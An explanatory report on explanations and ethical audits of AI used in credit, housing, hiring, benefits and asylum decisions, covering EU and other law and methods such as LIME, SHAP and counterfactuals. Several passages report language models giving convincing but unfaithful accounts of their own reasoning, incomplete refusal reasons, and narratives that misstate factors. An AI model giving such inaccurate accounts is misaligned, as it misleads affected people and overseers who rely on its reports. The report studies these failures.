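# Explaining and Auditing AI in Sensitive Decisions: What AI Assistants Must Explain and How Ethical Audits Work

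## What counts as an explanation, and what is an ethical audit?

Explanations and audits are the two main tools for holding an AI system to account when it helps make a serious decision about a person. Banks, employers and public agencies use such systems to sort applications for credit, jobs, housing and benefits. Some are statistical scoring models, which turn a person's details into a number such as a risk of default. Others are AI assistants, which are built on a language model and answer questions or do tasks in conversation. An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. An ethical audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, and the way an organisation uses it, meet stated ethical principles. The auditor gathers evidence and reports a finding.

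A sensitive decision seriously affects someone's money, liberty, health, work or access to services. The affected person is the one the decision is about, who is often not the person using the system. A provider builds or sells the system, and a deployer uses it to make or support decisions. For example, a city that buys a fraud-scoring model and uses it is a deployer.

### One refusal, four readers

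*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a test case based on the admission rules of US public housing. A family applies with net assets above the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Under the rules, either fact alone bars admission. A language model, given the rules and the application, writes that the family was refused because its assets are over the limit. This is true, but if the family brings its assets down and applies again, it will be refused again because it still owns the home.

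The family needs to know every obstacle to its admission and whether the facts on file are right. The caseworker who passes on the refusal needs to know in more detail which rules applied, on what evidence, and whether an exception might cover the home. An auditor can do little with one family's reasons and wants the records of many applications, along with the name of whoever approved the coded version of the rules. The developer wants to know whether the program matches the regulation, which a plainly worded letter can't show.

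The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar point in *What goes into an explanation?*, its guidance for organisations that use AI in decisions. The guidance lists staff, affected people and auditors as separate audiences who may need different levels of detail.

The difference is partly one of scope. An explanation of one decision covers why this family failed, while an explanation of a whole system covers how it treats anyone who might apply. In Arunkumar's version of the housing rules, 2,292 of the 2,304 possible combinations of facts (not counts of real families) end in refusal, and 2,204 of those refusals have at least two separate reasons, each sufficient on its own. A letter to a single applicant would not reveal this. With scoring models, the two explanations can differ further, since income may matter greatly across all applicants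 but hardly at all for one of them.

The ICO adds a distinction between process-based and outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and running the system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular case in everyday language. For fairness, the first would describe the deployer's tests for bias, and the second might show whether a similar applicant of a different ethnicity would have received the same answer. The ICO applies this distinction to six kinds of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A deployer that gives only process-based explanations may not tell the family the reasons for its decision.

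### What people want when they ask why

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to study how people explain things to one another. The most relevant finding here is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another they had expected. Miller calls the expected alternative the foil. People usually leave it unspoken, so a question like "Why were we refused?" is less simple than it looks. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, used this idea to build a program that explains nurses' rosters. When asked about an assignment, the program examines what would have gone wrong under the alternative, such as an understaffed shift.

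The housing family could have several foils in mind. If it means "refused rather than admitted", the answer has to include both the assets and the home. If it means "refused while our neighbours were admitted", the answer is whatever differs between the two households. If the family was admitted last year, it wants to know what has changed since, which may be a rule rather than anything about the family.

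Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two and treat those as the explanation. This works well enough in daily life, but it fails the housing family because the model picked only one of two reasons that were each sufficient. People also find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause. This is a problem for scoring models, since "applicants like you often default" may be close to all that a deployer can honestly offer.

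Explanation is also social. A good explainer fits the account to what the listener already believes. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) describe an older woman whose health app flags a worrying pattern. She asks why and gets fatigue counts and blood-pressure averages. The answer is accurate but confuses her, and she never mentions it to her doctor.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

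An explainer and a listener may also want different things. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to be trusted may do better with a convincing account than with the true cause. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a system with a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. The generator will tend to produce text that people find convincing, with no guarantee that it matches the model's workings. They imagine a judge who reads such a text alongside a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the text for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst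 case.

Plausibility is easy to measure by asking readers, but measuring faithfulness requires some independent knowledge of how the decision was made. Anyone with access to a rule-based program can read its rules, but nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because these tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

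Even a plausible and faithful explanation can fall short, like the sentence about the family's assets, which left the family stuck. A decision can also be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. Miller uses "justification" only for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026) applies the same distinction to benefits: knowing that age and employment history weighed most in a refusal does not settle whether it was legitimate to weigh them.

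### Three arrangements that look alike

The phrase "the AI explained its reasoning" covers three different situations, and much confusion comes from applying evidence about one to another.

*The assistant explains its own answer.* A recruiter gives an assistant ten CVs, it recommends one, and the recruiter asks why. The reply is a self-explanation, and it is faithful only if it describes what produced the recommendation. In a low-stakes example from Mathur and Desai, a traveller asks why an assistant chose a destination, and it answers that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. The traveller cannot tell whether those remarks drove the choice or the model put them together afterwards as a rationale. Many models also write out their working before they answer, but *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that this text, too, can be convincing without reliably reflecting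 what drives the result.

A specific stated reason can at least be tested. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose among short profiles in quiz questions and name what a rejected option lacked, then added the missing fact and asked again. The results were mixed. A clearer finding was that in about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile.

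*The assistant puts another system's decision into words.* In the housing case, rules or a scoring model decide, and the assistant writes the letter. The letter explains that system's reasoning, not the assistant's, so it is faithful if it matches the system's record. What happened inside the language model hardly matters. This makes the letter much easier to check than an explanation of the assistant's own reasoning, provided the assistant had the record to work from. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) compared language models that received a ranked list of the factors behind a credit score with models that had to work out the ranking themselves. Without the list, agreement with the real ranking was generally low.

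These explanations can still contain errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined whether model-written accounts got the direction of each factor right. Of the mistakes in direction, 86% presented a factor that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. An applicant who believed such a letter might try to undo something that had helped them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out that readers prefer prose like this to a table of numbers, which makes errors worse in a narrative than in a table.

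*The assistant advises an official who decides.* The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two such tools. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, and the other finds and summarises policy information about the claimant's country. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that the summarising tool is only an aid and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim.

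That description is fair about who signs the decision but less complete about what shapes it. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, by the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, observes that both tools write new text and so can leave out facts the official needs. In the pilot, specialists judged 9% of the interview summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them before officials saw them, according to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament. That safeguard has since weakened. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that Home Office experts had checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

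For a full explanation here, the official must give reasons for the decision, and someone must be able to say what the tool showed the official and what it left out. An official can give honest reasons without knowing that a summary dropped a page of testimony. Open Rights Group also found that claimants do not learn that AI summarised their case, so they have no reason to ask about it.

### What an ethical audit is

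Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, define ethics-based auditing as a structured process that assesses whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a person, a department or a piece of software. Publishing a code of conduct does not count as an audit, since the purpose is to show that the entity follows it. In their account, the audit covers what an organisation ought to do beyond its legal duties, and the organisation may choose its own principles. An organisation that picks undemanding principles will find them easy to meet, so readers of an audit should first check which principles it used.

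*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces modern AI audits to two traditions. The first is financial auditing, which aims to provide reassurance. From 1844, British law required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors, and auditors came to examine an organisation's records and controls. The second is social scientists' experiments to detect discrimination, often in the hope of exposing it. In a well-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback.

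The two traditions roughly match two kinds of audit. A governance audit examines rules, records and responsibilities. At a housing agency, auditors would ask who turned the regulation into code, who approved it, whether the agency logs its refusals and who hears appeals. An outcome audit examines the decisions people received, for instance by comparing refusal rates between groups over a year. An agency can do well on one and badly on the other. Testing a model on invented cases is useful but does not replace an outcome audit, because officials may overrule the model, or the deployer may use it on people it was never meant for.

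### Who can carry one out

Mökander and colleagues consider independence the essential condition, meaning that the auditor must work outside the organisation's regular chain of command. In practice, there are four possible types of auditor, and the more independent ones tend to have less access.

**The organisation itself** already has the code, data and staff. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders and the general public do not see internal audits as credible or independent. Internal audits are still common. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of whole AI systems rather than single components. It found that most had no external, independent auditor, and that over 66% were concepts or proposals.

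**A hired firm** is more independent, but its client pays it. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, warn of "audit washing", where the firm caters to the client's interests. For the largest AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and audit jobs.

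**A public auditor** acts for the state. In the United States, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that the Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general supplement agencies' own audit units, which may miss the same problems as the teams they review. But Hartmann and colleagues doubt that a state inspector is truly independent when inspecting the state's own system.

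**An outsider without permission** may be a researcher, a journalist or a campaign group. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) adds specialised law firms. Open Rights Group's asylum investigation is an example, since the group had no contract with the Home Office and relied on help from two members of Parliament. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would not call such work an audit, because it reserves the term for examinations with formal access to the system and a definite result, such as a pass or a fail. Hartmann and colleagues include outsiders and consider them indispensable. Their position seems better for sensitive decisions, since requiring permission would let an organisation choose who may examine it. Formal access still matters, though, because an outsider can often show that something is wrong without being able to show why.

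### Why each tool needs the other

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used an algorithm to identify possible welfare fraud. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* notes that the algorithm treated weak Dutch language skills as a sign of risk. A faithful explanation to one resident would have listed language among the factors, and the resident could then have disputed the language score or objected to its use. But only someone comparing many cases could establish that the system was biased against immigrants and frequently labelled them as fraudsters, as Hartmann and colleagues describe.

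An audit cannot establish whether the resident's own file is correct. Her refusal may be sound or may rest on a mistyped sum, whether or not her group fares worse on average. Auditors also need explanations to find the cause of a disparity, and these can mislead them. Mökander and colleagues caution that a tool that shows how much each input contributed may miss a protected characteristic acting through a proxy, as migrant background can through language skill. They also say auditors should verify that an organisation keeps enough documentation to answer questions from the people it makes decisions about.

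## What must be explained by law, and to whom?

In the European Union, the main legal right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over what that phrase requires, and much of the answer came from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

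### The refused phone contract

The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had provided the assessment.

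CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from saying more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the company gave CK no further information. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had done enough.

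CK sued again. The Vienna court now had to decide exactly what the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data used to build each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in an age band alike.

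The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced using the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so she could check its explanation against other results.

The score that the company had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unfit for a payment of €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the disclosed information was false. It reasoned that the right of access would be useless if controllers could give false explanations that nobody could test.

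### What the Court required

The CJEU held that an affected person may require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result such as a credit profile. Because of the words "actually applied", the explanation must be faithful to the calculation the controller used. A clear and convincing account of a different calculation would not meet the legal duty.

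The Court also required the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The expert's list therefore did not become a general minimum, and a controller does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. But a controller cannot avoid giving an explanation by claiming that its system is too complicated to explain.

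For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". A person may still be unable to act on it, as the housing family's two obstacles suggest.

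The Court derived this largely from the purpose of the right. Under Article 22(3), people subject to an automated decision may obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. They can't do the last two properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful" across the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions stress usefulness, the Romanian version stresses relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so accurate information that is of no use to the person would not be enough.

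CK's contradictory scores are a separate issue. The general right of access in Article 15 lets her check her personal data, including a credit profile that the company made about her but never showed her. If the real profile differs from the one she received, the company must explain the difference.

The Court held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Because each case needs its own balancing, EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

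This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, which helps people like CK, but she may still have to take an official's word that the explanation matches the calculation. Few people would pursue the refusal of a cheap phone contract for as long as she did. The CJEU answered more than five years after CK had won a final ruling in Austria, and it only interpreted the law and sent the case back to Vienna.

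### When a score counts as a decision

CK's rights depended on an earlier case about who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the decisions.

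If that were right, nobody would owe OQ a proper explanation. SCHUFA had the information but said it took no decision, and the bank that took the decision did not have the information. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that treating the score as a "preparatory act" would risk circumventing Article 22.

The CJEU (2023) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition because it was automated profiling. It met the third because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A score is therefore itself a decision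 when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law website, the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do with the scores. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if evidence showed that lenders often overrode it. The deployer's records are therefore important, but an affected person rarely has them.

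When a score counts as a decision, the law restricts its use as well as requiring an explanation. The CJEU reads Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. A controller may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

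In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR did not create a right to an explanation of individual automated decisions. The clearest reference to explaining a decision already reached is in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, and recitals are not binding on their own. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists human intervention, a chance to be heard and a chance to contest the decision, but not explanation. They read Article 15 as requiring only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is hardly "meaningful", as Article 15 requires, if it doesn't help a person use their rights, so the binding text already amounted to a right to explanation.

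*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* largely settles this in favour of Selbst and Powles. The CJEU found that, for decisions under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The court used recital 71 to interpret the article, which answers the objection that a recital alone can't create a right. The sceptics still have a point about the right's reach, because the ruling concerns automated decisions and most sensitive decisions involve a person at some stage.

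In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, one of which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. The consultancy usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the parts of the Commission's package outside the AI Act are still in the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

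### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision that affects them if the deployer based it on a high-risk system's output. The decision need not be solely automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

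The deployer then owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A refused job applicant could ask whether software ranked her, what the recruiter did with the ranking, and why the firm turned her down. Her claim is against the employer, even if another company built the software.

The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including tools for selecting job applicants, assessing students, deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, and pricing life and health insurance. The list has gaps. The credit-scoring entry excludes software that detects financial fraud, and no entry names tenant screening by private landlords, although a screening tool that scores creditworthiness could fall under the credit-scoring entry.

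Article 86 has three exclusions. It does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the software that helps run a water supply. EU or national law may restrict the right. And the right applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide it, which makes the GDPR relevant again. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR right does. The words "to the extent" allow a narrower reading, in which Article 86 could still entitle people to something the GDPR does not, such as an account of the system's role in the procedure.

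According to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc, the new right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That seems correct for a fully automated credit refusal. It is less convincing when people make decisions with AI advice, because the GDPR right often doesn't apply to those decisions and the Article 86 right could be the only one available.

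Article 86 also sets few procedural rules. It gives no deadline for explanations, whereas a controller normally has one month to answer a GDPR request. BEUC wants more than the article requires. It proposes official guidelines that encourage deployers to explain without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. It also wants each explanation to contain enough for the person to spot a breach of the Act and complain to the authority that enforces it.

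### Did the 2026 amendments postpone Article 86?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not postpone it, but it has almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, in which point 40 delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on high-risk systems. For the systems in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027.

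The European Commission's *Article 86*, a page that displays the amended Act and marks every change, shows no changes to this article, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore applies from the Act's general date of application, which is still 2 August 2026.

However, Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes the Chapter III rules that classify systems as high-risk among those delayed until December 2027. A claimant might answer that Annex III already lists the systems and has not been postponed.

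Article 111(2) makes that argument hard to sustain. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after it. Every system in use today predates December 2027. The most natural reading is that Article 86 formally applies but gives people almost nothing to claim yet.

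Some systems might never have to comply. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring tool marketed before the new date "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it. The final text kept the provision that worried her. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

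Many older pages give the date 2 August 2026. An Austrian ministry's guide, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gives it for Article 86. That date is still formally correct for Article 86 but wrong for the duties on high-risk systems.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. These requirements apply whether software or a loan officer made the decision.

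Under Regulation B, a lender can't simply state that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. An assistant that writes a refusal letter from guessed factors would put the lender in breach. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. That statement was guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

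A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, addresses the problem OQ faced in Germany. A lender that relies on an outside agency's credit score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The lender must also name the agency, so the applicant can request her file and dispute mistakes.

These notices can lack detail because lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice may cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The GDPR right promises a fuller account of how the decision was made, but an American applicant gets reasons without first having to prove that a machine made the decision.

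The duty to give reasons applies only to credit decisions. An employer or landlord that rejects someone because of a background report must tell them so and name the company that supplied it, but federal law doesn't require a list of reasons. New York City's hiring law requires a bias audit and notice that an automated tool is in use, but doesn't require employers to explain individual rejections.

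### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rule on automated decisions. New provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR in February 2026. The general restriction on solely automated decisions now mainly covers those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations may make other significant decisions automatically if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

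The Act also defines a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in it. Clicking "approve" without looking would presumably not count as meaningful involvement. Reading an AI summary and then reasoning about the case probably would, so the Home Office's asylum tools are likely to fall outside these safeguards. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account, but it does not bind them.

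Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. The Treasury Board, which sets rules for the federal administration, has revised it several times, most recently in 2025. A department must assess a system's likely impact before using it, and the requirements, including those on explanation, become stricter as the impact rises. The directive covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace the official. But it is an internal government rule, so it doesn't cover banks or private employers, and it doesn't give applicants a statutory right like the one CK used.

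### Two rulings about whole systems

The duties described so far concern decisions about individuals. Courts in the Netherlands and Spain have also ruled on what the state must reveal about a system as a whole.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from many public bodies and flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. A flag could lead to an investigation but did not itself stop anyone's benefits. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked. The law also did not require the state to tell people that it had flagged them. The government did not appeal. Because the court relied on human rights law, it did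 not have to decide whether a flag was an automated decision under the GDPR, so the ruling is useful for challenging systems used only to advise.

The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, government software that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on electricity. Civio, a foundation that does investigative journalism, believed the program was wrongly refusing eligible people, and in 2018 it asked for the source code. The government cited intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those decisions and ordered access, holding that the public interest in checking how such a program applies the law outweighed the state's objections.

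This order can be reconciled with the CJEU's view that a bare algorithm explains nothing, because the two courts had different readers in mind. CK needed a short account she could use to contest a refusal, whereas Civio had the skills to examine the code for errors affecting thousands of households. BOSCO also applies fixed rules that a programmer can read, so the same order would achieve much less with a language model.

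### When an assistant only advises

Many organisations use AI assistants to rank, summarise or recommend and leave the final decision to a person. The table shows how the main duties apply in that case.

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | Does it apply when a person decides with AI advice? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The controller | Only if the advice largely determines the outcome |
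| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Yes, for listed high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 at the earliest |
| US credit rules | The lender | Yes |
| UK rules since 2026 | The controller | Only if the person's involvement is not meaningful |
| Canada's directive | The federal department | Yes |

The GDPR is the hardest to apply. Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to rank 200 applicants and interviews the top ten without reading the rest. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking looks like a decision about the other 190. An employer could reply that SCHUFA concerned an outside agency and a gap in which nobody could explain the score, whereas here the employer both holds the ranking and makes the decision. That weakens the argument based on the gap, but still no person considered those 190 applicants. The ranking should therefore count as a decision, though the CJEU did not say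 so in SCHUFA.

The rule is harder to apply to summaries. An official who reads one, as with the Home Office's interview summaries, may never learn what the assistant left out. A summary also has no score to follow or ignore, so a court can't easily determine how strongly the official drew on it. American lending law has a similar limit. It requires lenders to state the factors they considered, which don't include facts that an assistant left out.

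Article 86 comes closest to covering this, because the deployer must explain the system's role. But that duty applies only to high-risk systems, and under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in a listed area may fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A provider could describe a summarising tool that way. The authorities can challenge such a classification, and the Commission published draft guidelines on it in May 2026. According to FPF, the final version is due by August 2027.

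Article 26(11) of the AI Act will also require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. That duty is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so it too will not apply until December 2027.

People may be least protected when an official pastes their file into a general-purpose assistant without telling anyone. Annex III covers systems intended for listed uses, and the assistant's provider may never have intended it to judge benefit claims. If the agency formally adopts the assistant for that purpose, the Act can treat the agency as the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow. But if an official uses the assistant informally, the agency may have no record of this and can't explain the assistant's role if it doesn't know the assistant was used.

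## How are a model's decisions explained after the fact, and where does this fail?

Under EU law, a company that automatically refuses someone must explain the procedure it actually applied. This is easy if the procedure is a short list of rules. But a scoring model may combine a hundred or more inputs in ways that even its developers can't follow, so companies often use separate software to explain each decision afterward. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation.

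Three well-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score each input (or "feature") by its share in the result. Counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU suggested for credit profiles like CK's, describe what would have changed the result.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea was that a complicated model may behave simply around a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. For a refused loan, the software would take these steps:

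1. Describe the application in terms a person can read, such as "has missed a payment".
2. Create a large number of variants by removing some of these features at random.
3. Run the scoring model on every variant and record the results.
4. Give the most weight to the variants that are most like the real application.
5. Pick a handful of features and fit a simple weighted sum that reproduces the results as closely as possible.
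6. Report the weights in that sum as the explanation.

LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $f$ is the real model and $\pi_x$ measures how close a variant is to the application $x$. The term $L$ grows as $g$ matches $f$ less well near $x$. The term $\Omega$ grows as $g$ becomes more complex, and it is included because a longer explanation might match the model better but fewer people could follow it.

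LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. In one demonstration, a program sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer can act on a finding like that even if the weights LIME gives each word are only approximate.

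A refused applicant needs a more precise explanation. If the model's behaviour changes sharply between very similar applications, no weighted sum will match it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the software measure the mismatch and show it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies further uncertainty in the fitting, because the variants are random and two runs on the same application can produce different weights.

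### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to models under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the facts about an applicant, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

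The calculation starts from the average score, as if the model knew nothing about this person. It then adds the facts one at a time and records how much each one moves the score. The order can matter, so the method does this for every possible order and averages the results. For a fact $i$, the Shapley value is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

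$F$ is the set of all facts, $S$ is a group of facts that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average score given only the facts in $S$. The part in square brackets is the change in that average score when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$.

Most models can't run with facts missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other people's records and averages the results. Those other people form the baseline. An exact calculation has to consider every possible group of facts. Twenty facts make over a million groups, so in practice the software estimates the result from a sample of them.

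Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of separate contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the actual score, and a missing feature must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the score as before, whatever the other inputs are, the contribution assigned to that feature must not fall. None of these conditions concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something, which is often what the applicant wants to know, so the proof does not establish SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, as the one correct way to explain a decision.

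### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. The applicant can see what to dispute or change, and the company doesn't have to reveal how its model works. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who also argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, proposed this type as one that companies could give anyway.

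The software searches for an altered application $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's score for the altered application, $y'$ is the score the applicant needs, and $d$ is the distance between the real application and the altered one. The software raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. The result is the smallest change it can find that does the job.

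Which changes count as small depends on how the developer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. With a basic distance measure, one suggested change included a grade average of minus 1.6, which is impossible. The suggestions from a better measure changed only exam scores and race.

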